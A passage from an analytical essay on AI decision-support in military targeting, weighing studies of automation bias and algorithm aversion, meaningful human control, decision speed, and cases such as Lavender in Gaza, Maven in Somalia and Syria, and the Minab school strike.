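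Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, but their counts make that doubtful. The bottom row seems to show both groups rejecting good advice nearly half the time. Yet random assignment implies that the AI was right in only about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers recorded 229 rejections. Taken literally, these figures mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, many of them had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, since cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about following bad advice but poor evidence about rejecting good advice.

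Kahn and colleagues also argue that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Believing the description was sensible, but in this experiment it did not indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers randomised right and wrong advice for both kinds of adviser. An officer in a headquarters who relied on such descriptions would have well-calibrated trust only if the software's testers had described it accurately.

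It is unclear why the cadets did better, and Kahn and colleagues leave the cause open. One difference is that the cadets were better at the task. The public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Yet the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Cadets also had much more background in AI, but in the same analysis background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which makes it harder to credit AI education. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

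The two groups also answered three years apart, the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. People's willingness to follow an AI might well have changed in those years, although Kahn and colleagues rightly reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. The cadets were also students, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

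The experiment also could not test errors of omission, because respondents always had an aircraft to identify and could not revise their answer in rounds without advice. But when a commander looks at a map of selected tracks, the vehicle or clinic that matters may not be on the screen at all. A low rate of commission errors among cadets does not show how often they would notice that something was missing.

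### Experiments with serving personnel

Studies of serving military personnel also cast doubt on the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The American military draws its generals and admirals from this group, and most of those surveyed were between 36 and 55 years old. Each officer read several randomly varied descriptions of an AI system in a large war and rated their trust in it.

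On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the systems with the highest precision in the survey and 0.59 for those with the lowest. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when a human kept some control. Lushenko contrasts these results with earlier claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that officers have sensible opinions about which systems deserve trust, but the survey did not measure how they would behave with a recommendation on the screen. The people in Skitka's simulator also knew that their aid was fallible, and they still missed 41 percent of the problems it failed to announce.

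*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to the real task by using a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

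In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, and they found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical writers have so often repeated the assumption of automatic deference to software that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, but he also warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

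His complaint is fair, but people can prefer human advice to machine advice and still rely too much on the machine. Suppose analysts and software each propose 100 strikes, and 50 in each set are sound. Officers approve 70 of the analysts' proposals and 60 of the software's. They are more sceptical of the software, but they still approve at least ten of its unsound strikes. To find automation bias, researchers therefore have to compare approvals of machine advice with its accuracy, as well as with approvals of human advice. Participants in an experiment also know that nobody will die, which could make them either more careless or more willing to refuse than in a war.

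### Opacity and explanations

People find it hard to judge when to rely on a system if they cannot see how it reached its result. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if someone could understand it but the people using it cannot. They may lack the training, or the model may have too many internal connections for anyone to work through. Developers may also retrain it every few weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version.

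A system is opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, can fully understand it. With machine learning, developers may be unable to tell which parts of a model's behaviour result from their own choices and which from patterns in the data. Wood and Rebera hold that almost all systems trained on large data sets are opaque in both ways.

Opacity does less harm when the user can check the result independently. In an example from Wood and Rebera, recognition software flags an unarmed man as a threat. The reviewer does not know why, but can see from the video that he has no weapon. A score for how likely someone is to belong to an armed group is much harder to check, because the reviewer would have to know which calls, contacts or journeys had raised it.

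Developers of "explainable AI" try to supply such reasons. Their software may highlight the part of a picture that most affected the result, or list the records behind a score. In the example of the truck beside the compound, the language model's summary, "probable launcher, known depot, associated signal," already looks like an explanation. An officer could easily read it as three independent reasons to strike. It leaves out that the depot record may be ten years old and that the signal came from somewhere within 400 metres. Without those details, the officer may feel surer than the score of 0.87 alone would justify. A language model can also write a fluent reason that has nothing to do with how the image-recognition model produced its label.

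Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. Designs that got users to question the output and verify it independently worked better. For the truck, the system could show the date of the depot record beside the word "depot" and open the original video before the officer can nominate the target.

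Increased trust is therefore a poor measure of how good an explanation is. Suppose officers without explanations accept 60 of 100 correct recommendations and 30 of 100 wrong ones. With one kind of explanation, they accept 80 correct and 50 wrong. They are less averse to the machine's advice but no better at telling good advice from bad, and they accept 20 more wrong recommendations. With another kind, they accept 80 correct and 15 wrong, so they have become better at telling the two apart.

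Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information closed the gap between human and machine advice. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by Schneier on Security, adds that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. The Israeli results leave open whether the added detail helped participants spot weak recommendations or mainly made the software seem as trustworthy as an intelligence officer. In the second case, it may have replaced aversion with automation bias.

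### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Writers in this debate often cite two military disasters but disagree about what they illustrate. In one, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. French and Lindsay treat this as automation bias. They say the ship's Aegis combat system misidentified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter and nobody in a command crew of eighteen disagreed. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion. They say Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

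The findings of the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, are closer to Kahn and colleagues' account but fit neither account exactly. Aegis had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. A sailor who had linked the aircraft to a military code labelled it an F-14, and others in the control room adopted the label. The investigators suspected that stress had distorted how the crew read their data. The crew disregarded correct information from the machine and relied on a colleague's mistaken label, which may have seemed as reliable as the radar data once others were using it.

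During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate incident, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. Organisational practice made it worse by favouring the automated settings. According to the writer Peter Singer, cited by French and Lindsay, the soldiers could veto the system but were unwilling to overrule what they saw as the computer's better judgement.

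The word "unwilling" puts most of the responsibility on the soldiers. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its 2004 summary of the Tornado accident, described crews who had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Kahn and colleagues distinguish operators' own bias from problems in an army's procedures. If senior officers write procedures instructing operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, those officers are at fault, even if the operators have no bias of their own. An experiment on individual cadets would not detect this problem in the procedures.

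More scepticism towards the machine might have saved the Tornado's crew, but it could have made matters worse on the Vincennes, where the radar data were right and the crew needed to believe them. Another look at the aircraft's flight path might have helped in both cases. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The ministry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

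## How speed and numbers displace judgement

Even when commanders know exactly what a target is, unlike the Patriot crew, they still have to judge whether to attack it. Proportionality requires them to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and there is no common measure for comparing injuries to people living nearby with the destruction of a radar station.

A commander can have good or bad reasons for striking a radar. It matters whether the radar is guiding missiles towards a crowded port, whether a second radar could replace it, and whether people living nearby leave home at eight every morning. Judgement here means recognising which facts matter in the particular case, weighing them, and being able to defend the decision to someone else.

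A lawful attack may still be unwise. According to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser consider whether they should. The essay gives the example of an enemy leader responsible for scores of coalition deaths. Intelligence officers have located him, and the estimated civilian harm is within legal limits. But his compound is near a site of great cultural significance, and he is in talks with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire. He is about to leave, and nobody knows where he is going. A computer can estimate the blast damage, but a person has to decide how much the talks are worth and answer for the choice.

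In a submission to the United Nations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that well-designed decision-support systems may reduce civilian harm. But it says humans must still determine whether an attack is lawful, because the law binds the people who use a system, not the system itself.

### Deciding, approving and failing to object

Commanders decide on an attack when they consider what they want to achieve and the alternatives, including not attacking, and choose for their own reasons. They approve an attack when they accept a proposal that someone else, or a machine, has prepared. They fail to object when they do nothing to stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead.

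In the example of the truck beside the compound, a commander who asks what the supposed launcher threatens, and whether a roadblock would be enough, is deciding what to do. A commander who only reads the nomination and clicks "approve" is accepting it without weighing those questions. If the software sent the order after 60 seconds unless somebody pressed "stop", the order would go out even if the commander did nothing. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, describes a similar range, from systems that offer options for people to accept or reject to systems that act while people monitor them.

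Approving a proposal can involve as much thought as deciding from scratch. *Meaningful human command* (2023) draws on the philosopher John Stuart Mill for the view that people can use advice and still decide autonomously, provided that they apply their own reasons to it. But the record shows the same click whether the approval was careful or careless. Approval can also become a mere failure to object without any change in the formal rules, for instance if refusing requires a written explanation and approving takes one click.

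Meaningful human control is a standard for telling these cases apart. It requires human involvement in the use of force to be informed and timely enough to change the outcome. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and Drinkall observes that decision-support systems are often peripheral to that debate even though they can shape command. Suppose the drone video of the truck showed drilling equipment. The commander had meaningful control only if they could open the video, had time to watch it, knew enough to recognise a drilling rig and had the authority to refuse. If any of these conditions was missing, requiring the commander's approval would not have protected the crew.

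The standard does not require commanders to refuse often. An officer who approves 100 nominations out of 100 may have approved them without scrutiny, or all 100 may have been sound.

Manson told Hendrix that US military leaders like to promise a "human in the loop", but US policy uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which she thinks implies something more like supervision. When she reported on the Maven team in 2023 and 2024, the team's model of the decision cycle had humans at six points. Computers were replacing them at three, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

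People can keep the final say and still exercise very little judgement. The software may determine which options they see, or replace a question that has no numerical answer with a score. People may also become so used to its pace that anyone who stops to check seems to be obstructing the work.

### Options that never reach the screen

The commander in the truck example was shown a list with a drone strike, an artillery strike and a jet strike, but not the options of following the truck, blocking the road or waiting. The commander could still have thought of those, but a ranked list of weapons makes it easy to treat the choice of weapon as the whole decision. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user picks a target the AI has detected and compares the available weapons by time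 to strike, distance and fuel. Those figures help a commander choose how to attack but have little bearing on whether to attack.

The essay in War on the Rocks uses the term "triage trap" for workflows that quietly determine which options a commander sees. In its example, ceasefire talks would affect a computer's ranking only if someone had entered information about them, and the people who maintain target data might not have clearance to know about the talks.

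Human staffs also discard most options before a briefing. But a commander can ask a staff officer what they rejected and why, and may know from experience that the officer dislikes slow plans. A short list is most dangerous when it looks complete, so designers could have software list the rejected options and always include "wait" among the choices.

### From weighing to scoring

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025) argues that numbers can displace legal judgement. Dorsey starts from the premise that proportionality requires a reasonable commander to judge the circumstances of each attack, and that this judgement cannot be reduced to a calculation.

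When software ranks options by their chance of success and expected civilian deaths, whoever set the penalty for each death has already weighed one against the other, perhaps years earlier and without knowing anything about the target. Suppose the software takes each option's percentage chance of success and subtracts five points for every expected civilian death. A large bomb with a 90 percent chance of success and four expected deaths scores 70. A small one with a 75 percent chance and two expected deaths scores 65, so the large bomb ranks first. If the designers subtract ten points per death instead, the scores are 50 and 55, and the small bomb ranks first.

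Dorsey next argues that armed forces were already turning such judgements into numbers before AI. She mentions casualty estimates, blast-radius calculations and the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer must refer a strike to a superior. The United States set this value at zero in some operations and reportedly at 30 in others, and had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018. The value determined who had to approve a strike and was not supposed to define what was lawful.

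Even so, a cut-off can direct attention to the wrong cases. Suppose the cut-off is ten expected civilian deaths. The local officer decides whether to strike a lone lookout when nine civilians are expected to die, while a strike that would stop a rocket attack on a city goes up for review because eleven are expected to die. The strike on the lookout is far more likely to be disproportionate, but it gets less scrutiny.

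Dorsey argues that decision-support systems extend this reliance on numbers because they use statistical models, enter the targeting cycle at several stages and operate at great speed and scale. They can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose one house always has three civilians in it, while another is empty nine evenings out of ten and hosts a gathering of 30 on the tenth. The expected number of civilians is three in both cases. If the screen shows only "3", the commander has no reason to check whether the gathering is tonight, although doing so could save 30 people. Estimates may also leave out later effects, such as deaths in a hospital that loses power.

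Dorsey's remaining premise is that as software guides more of the assessment, commanders may become less able to reason about the context for themselves. One way this could happen is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. A commander who has read an estimate of 3 civilian casualties and then hears about a wedding next door might raise it to 10, when someone starting afresh would say 40. She concludes that an attack could have an algorithmic justification and still break the law, and that speed and scale could increase civilian harm.

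The psychological premise is the least certain part of Dorsey's argument. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were especially reluctant to follow the software when a strike would cause high collateral damage, which suggests that a high estimate can make people more careful. But the experiment did not test whether people adjust a low estimate far enough when they learn something new. Commanders also need estimates, because they cannot judge whether harm is excessive without some idea of how many people an attack may hurt. Leaving aside whether treating lives as numbers is an affront to dignity, Dorsey's argument is strong against letting an estimate settle whether harm is excessive, but much weaker against making estimates at all.

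### When checking looks like obstruction

The acceleration pressure that Klaus describes leads colleagues in a headquarters to expect quick answers from each other. Individuals therefore keep their doubts to themselves, and those who insist on checking may face peer pressure or even bullying. Klaus thinks military culture makes this more likely, and cites the axiom that a good plan now is better than a perfect one next week.

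Suppose one approving officer receives a nomination every 86 seconds. If the officer spends ten minutes checking one of them, about seven more will be waiting by the end, and everyone in the room can see the queue. If the check shows that a nominated truck is a drilling rig, it prevents an attack, but that benefit may not appear in any performance figures.

This pressure differs from automation bias because it can affect people who do not trust the machine. An officer may suspect that a nomination is wrong and approve it anyway to avoid holding up the others. Experiments that test people alone with a screen would not detect this pressure. It may be weaker in headquarters that reward officers who catch mistakes.

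Katrina Manson has reported on an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the AI at first and then came round to it, according to GZERO Media's summary of an interview with her. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. Manson thinks the work behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding.

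The targeter's account shows that someone can notice their own checking becoming a formality and carry on clicking. But it is one soldier's testimony, retold by a journalist, and does not show how common the experience is. The summary does not say how many of the targets were wrong or how many people reviewed them after him. He was accepting potential targets and may have had no authority to order a strike. He may even have been right to accept them all. GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*, an introduction to the same interview, claims that operators are "increasingly" clicking this way, but it gives no count.

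### Minutes per target

According to the essay in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the widely reported pace at the start of the war with Iran, leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This is correct if one person makes all the decisions in turn. Several reviewers working at once can spend longer on each target.

If 20 reviewers, the number in the 18th Airborne Corps cell, worked for 24 hours without a break, they would have 28,800 minutes of working time between them. For 1,000 targets, that is 28.8 minutes of one reviewer's time per target.

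| | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty reviewers working 24 hours each | 28.8 staff-minutes per target | 5.8 staff-minutes per target |
| Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each | 14.4 staff-minutes per target | 2.9 staff-minutes per target |
| One commander approving every target for 24 hours | 86 seconds per target | 17 seconds per target |

If an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer each have to review a target, they must divide these minutes among them. At 5,000 targets a day, each would have less than two minutes per target, even if they never slept. Adding analysts doesn't give more time to a commander who has to approve every target personally, so a force that wants to go faster without cutting the commander's time per target must let more officers approve strikes.

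Manson's figure of 5,000 is the number of targets Maven can process in a day, not a count of strikes, and many processed targets may never reach a commander. Harper's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 342 a day, which would give the same 20 people 84 staff-minutes for each target. The real number of reviewers is not public and may be much higher.

Forces also prepare many targets long before a war. Suppose analysts spent months on 800 of the 1,000 targets, and each of those needs only a ten-minute check for changes on the day. Those checks take 8,000 staff-minutes and leave 104 staff-minutes for each of the other 200 targets. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that many targets in the first day's strikes were probably on the move and may not have been listed beforehand. The mix of prepared and new targets therefore affects the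 result as much as the total number does. So does the quality of the earlier work, which makes reports of shortened preparation before the strike on a school in Minab important.

The pace could rise further. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour* quotes a research report on the 18th Airborne Corps that describes the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of staff time for each decision, too little for most people to read a legal opinion, though not every tactical decision is a decision to strike.

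### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of these systems reply that people were not using the time saved for judgement anyway. Drew Cukor, the former chief of Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

Suppose a target used to need 97 minutes of information gathering and three of analysis, and software cuts the gathering to seven minutes. In the original 100 minutes, an analyst can now analyse one target for 93 minutes, ten for three minutes each, or five for 13 minutes each. The last option gives the force five times as many targets and more than four times as much analysis of each. Speed and judgement can therefore increase together, provided that commanders do not use all the time saved to process more targets.

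Analysts sometimes learned useful things while gathering data, however. An analyst who has to phone another unit for a depot's file may hear that the army moved out last year. CSIS claims that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because the interface lets people validate the AI's labels. This shows only that people can check the labels, and CSIS gives no measure of how well they do it.

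Some military planners intend to use the time AI saves for thinking. The US Army's *Field Artillery Professional Bulletin* describes a five-day pilot in which an artillery brigade and V Corps tried out AI-generated courses of action, and argues that staffs need AI partly to free planners for "critical refinement tasks". Admiral Cooper made a broader claim in a March 2026 post quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writing that humans will always make the final decisions, while AI can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. Commanders lose little if those processes consist of finding and formatting records, but they may lose a great deal if the processes include verifying targets.

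Slow decisions can also kill. Suppose the truck really is a launcher and will fire on a port in six minutes. If the attacker waits for the ten extra minutes of video that would have saved a drilling crew, people at the port would die. The law allows for this by requiring only feasible precautions. But this defence of speed applies to targets that are about to move or fire. A depot cannot move, and the attacker usually chooses when to hit it. Attackers sometimes have a good reason to hit fixed targets quickly, such as destroying air defences before they can shoot down aircraft, but without one, the urgency of hitting a launcher does not justify rushing a strike on a depot.

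Military staffs also used numbers long before AI. Armed forces have had decision-support systems since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), and the early ones relied on intricate decision trees. During the Vietnam War, American officials scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control, but subjective reports and manipulated data made the scores misleading. This history does not refute Dorsey, who accepts that AI continues an older trend, but it does mean that removing AI would not restore an age of pure judgement. Numbers can also prompt people to think, as when a cut-off of zero expected civilian deaths sends every strike above it to a senior officer.

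AI lets a headquarters produce more estimates, but it can leave staff knowing less about each one. A commander who receives a count of the houses around a target from software may not know that trees hid half the street, which an analyst counting by hand would have noticed.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Manson told Hendrix that judging whether speed has weakened vetting would require the military to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. These records would be most useful if they separated fixed targets from moving ones and covered the period before Maven was adopted. If review time per fixed target, such as a depot, rose after a headquarters adopted Maven, at least some of the saved time went to deliberation. If review time fell while the number of strikes grew, the force was probably using the saved time to attack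 more targets.

Exercises could test whether people are thinking, which time alone does not show. Testers could hide 50 false nominations among 1,000 and have the same staff review them at two speeds. If the staff caught 40 at the slower pace and 15 at the faster one, speed would have made them miss 25 more. Testers could also have a senior officer ask for faster results halfway through, and see whether people stopped requesting more surveillance. That would directly test Klaus's prediction about peer pressure. To test for anchoring, they could give some commanders a computer's estimate before the intelligence file and others the file first.

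Investigators would also need to know what happened to civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined this question for early military AI in Somalia. Comparisons of civilian harm need both the harm per strike and the total. If software halves civilian deaths per strike but a force carries out five times as many strikes, total civilian deaths still rise by 150 percent.

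## Cases from Gaza, Syria, Somalia and Iran

Militaries have released few of the records needed for such comparisons. Most public knowledge of AI-assisted targeting comes from journalists, groups that monitor civilian harm, and anonymous officials. Usually, the strike and the deaths are well documented, but only one or two accounts describe the software's role.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Gospel, which mainly proposes buildings, let Israel's military produce targets far faster than before. Aviv Kochavi, who had recently stepped down as chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the military used to identify about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the fighting of May 2021, he said, the machine produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. In the war that began in October 2023, the military said it had struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day.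 It has not published how many of these Gospel proposed.

In *A mass assassination factory*, published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2023) reported that target files for private homes included an estimate of how many civilians would die. If his unnamed sources are right, the people who approved these strikes knew roughly how many civilian deaths to expect, and better data would not have changed much.

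Abraham's 2024 investigation, *Lavender*, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. By their account, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew that about 10 percent of the names were wrong.

The 10 percent error rate reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred people the software had marked, so it is a share of the people on the list, not of Gaza's civilians. On a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people would not have been militants. The true number could be higher, because the checkers relied on other intelligence and on a particular definition of a militant. One source objected that the training data had included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom he did not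 consider fighters.

The people Lavender reportedly marked by mistake included police officers and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Most of these people resemble militants in communications data, much as the Al Jazeera bureau chief resembled a courier in the data Skynet analysed. These errors are the clearest reported example of data bias from a current war, although no outsider has tested the model.

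A shortage of staff does not explain the 20-second check very well. Twenty officers working 12 hours a day could have spent ten minutes checking each of 37,000 names in about 26 days, though commanders would have had to accept a slower campaign.

Israel's military denies the core of Abraham's account. It says it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The first denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture from early 2023, which the Guardian reported a year later. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find Hamas members during the 2021 fighting. But he stressed that people made the decisions, and because the lecture came before the next war, it is not evidence of how officers used Lavender in that war.

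Elizabeth Dwoskin's later account in the Washington Post, *Israel built an "AI factory" for war* (2024), focuses on the confidence levels that commanders accepted rather than the seconds an operator spent on each check. Kahn and colleagues also prefer that reading. The two accounts are compatible, since a commander who has decided to tolerate one wrong name in ten has little reason to require longer checks. Abraham's own sources said that the threshold changed, and that when commanders defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to propose police and civil defence workers as targets.

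Commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. Abraham's sources put the limit at 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant. In 100 such strikes, a 10 percent error rate would produce ten wrongly identified targets, while the limit would permit at least 1,500 civilian deaths. Actual deaths may have been far below the limit, and the military says it assesses proportionality for every target. Still, on the sources' figures, the limit commanders set could allow far more harm than the software's misidentifications would cause.

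### The car near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi reports that Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the men's car, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

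Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his friends were farm labourers. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book on the project.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a test of detection accuracy, but people were wrong about who was in it. Nobody has reported what the screen displayed or whether the commander saw more than a moving car beside a raid, so there is no good evidence of automation bias. But if Maven had missed the car, as the human observers did, the three men might well have got home safely. When software finds more objects, commanders must judge more often whether an object is a threat, and some of those judgements will be wrong.

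US officials have publicly connected Maven to very few individual strikes. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, says this was the military's first such declaration. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Moore's statement does not establish that a Maven error led to his death. Shabibi writes that the number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

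### Somalia before and after Maven

Manson reports that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars records to compare the two years before its arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes Shabibi's article, gives the counts used to calculate the rates below.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
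|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier death rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

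The higher rate is also weak evidence that the risk per strike increased. The reported fractions imply that roughly 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians. With so few cases, chance alone could easily produce a difference this large.

Airwars's records have changed over time. In February 2020 it put the minimum civilian death toll in Somalia since 2007 at 71, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The newer minimums total 104 for just four of those years, so Airwars must have added or reclassified cases. The American command for Africa acknowledged only two deaths in 2020, which shows how widely counts can differ.

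President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in Somalia before Maven was introduced there. The Obama-era rules required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities", which lifted those restrictions (The Intercept, 2019). The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The looser rules therefore covered about eight months of Shabibi's "before" period and all of his "after" period.

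Much of the increase in strikes appears to have come before Maven, with a further increase afterwards. The War Horse, an American military news site, counts 19 strikes in 2016. If Airwars had the same figure for that year, the other 45 of its 64 earlier strikes fell in the remaining twelve months of the "before" period, nearly all of them in 2017. The pace would then have risen from 1.6 strikes a month in 2016 to 3.8 in those twelve months and 6.4 after Maven arrived. This estimate is rough because the two sources may define strikes differently.

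Other sources support the earlier part of that timeline. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* archives a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's total. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reports that attacks in Somalia tripled almost immediately after Trump loosened the safeguards. It quotes Thomas Waldhauser, then the US commander for Africa, as saying that the looser rules let the military attack targets faster. One of the newspaper's own sources said that strikes in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions, such as the absence of civilians, and that commanders in Africa required less.

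Air strikes also killed civilians before Maven arrived. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) examines cases at Farah Waeys on 16 October 2017 and Darusalaam on 12 November 2017. Totals for whole presidencies are less useful for separating the two causes. Garowe Online's *US military conducts record airstrikes in Somalia* gives 48 strikes for Obama's eight years and 219 for Trump's first term, but Maven was present for three of Trump's four years.

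The choice of Somalia for an early trial also makes it harder to attribute civilian harm there to the software. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. If the military tried new software where oversight was loosest, civilian harm might have risen even without it.

Maven may still have caused some of the additional strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. To separate the causes, investigators would need to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi himself calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from the available cases.

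According to his article's headline, civilian deaths rose when the military implemented AI. The timing is accurate, but readers may infer that AI caused the rise, which the data cannot establish. Palantir told him that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somali data don't support that claim either, though they mostly concern an early version of Maven. Shabibi, citing Manson, writes that the first models detected objects with under 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes under 10 percent.

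### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab while children were inside. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) calls it the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

The counts of the dead differ mainly over adults. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Iranian reporting, gives 168, also including 123 children. An October letter from more than 70 Democratic lawmakers, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), gives 175, including 120 children. In March, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible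 for Iran school attack* (2026) reported 168 students and 14 teachers, which does not fit the other counts of children. The 168 was probably the total death toll, mistaken for the number of students. Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* lists among the dead 26 teachers, a bus driver, a pharmacy worker and parents who had come to collect their children.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the explanation of how the strike happened comes mostly from unnamed officials. In October, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon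 said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, after the elections, the causes were still officially unexplained, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays a report in The Atlantic.

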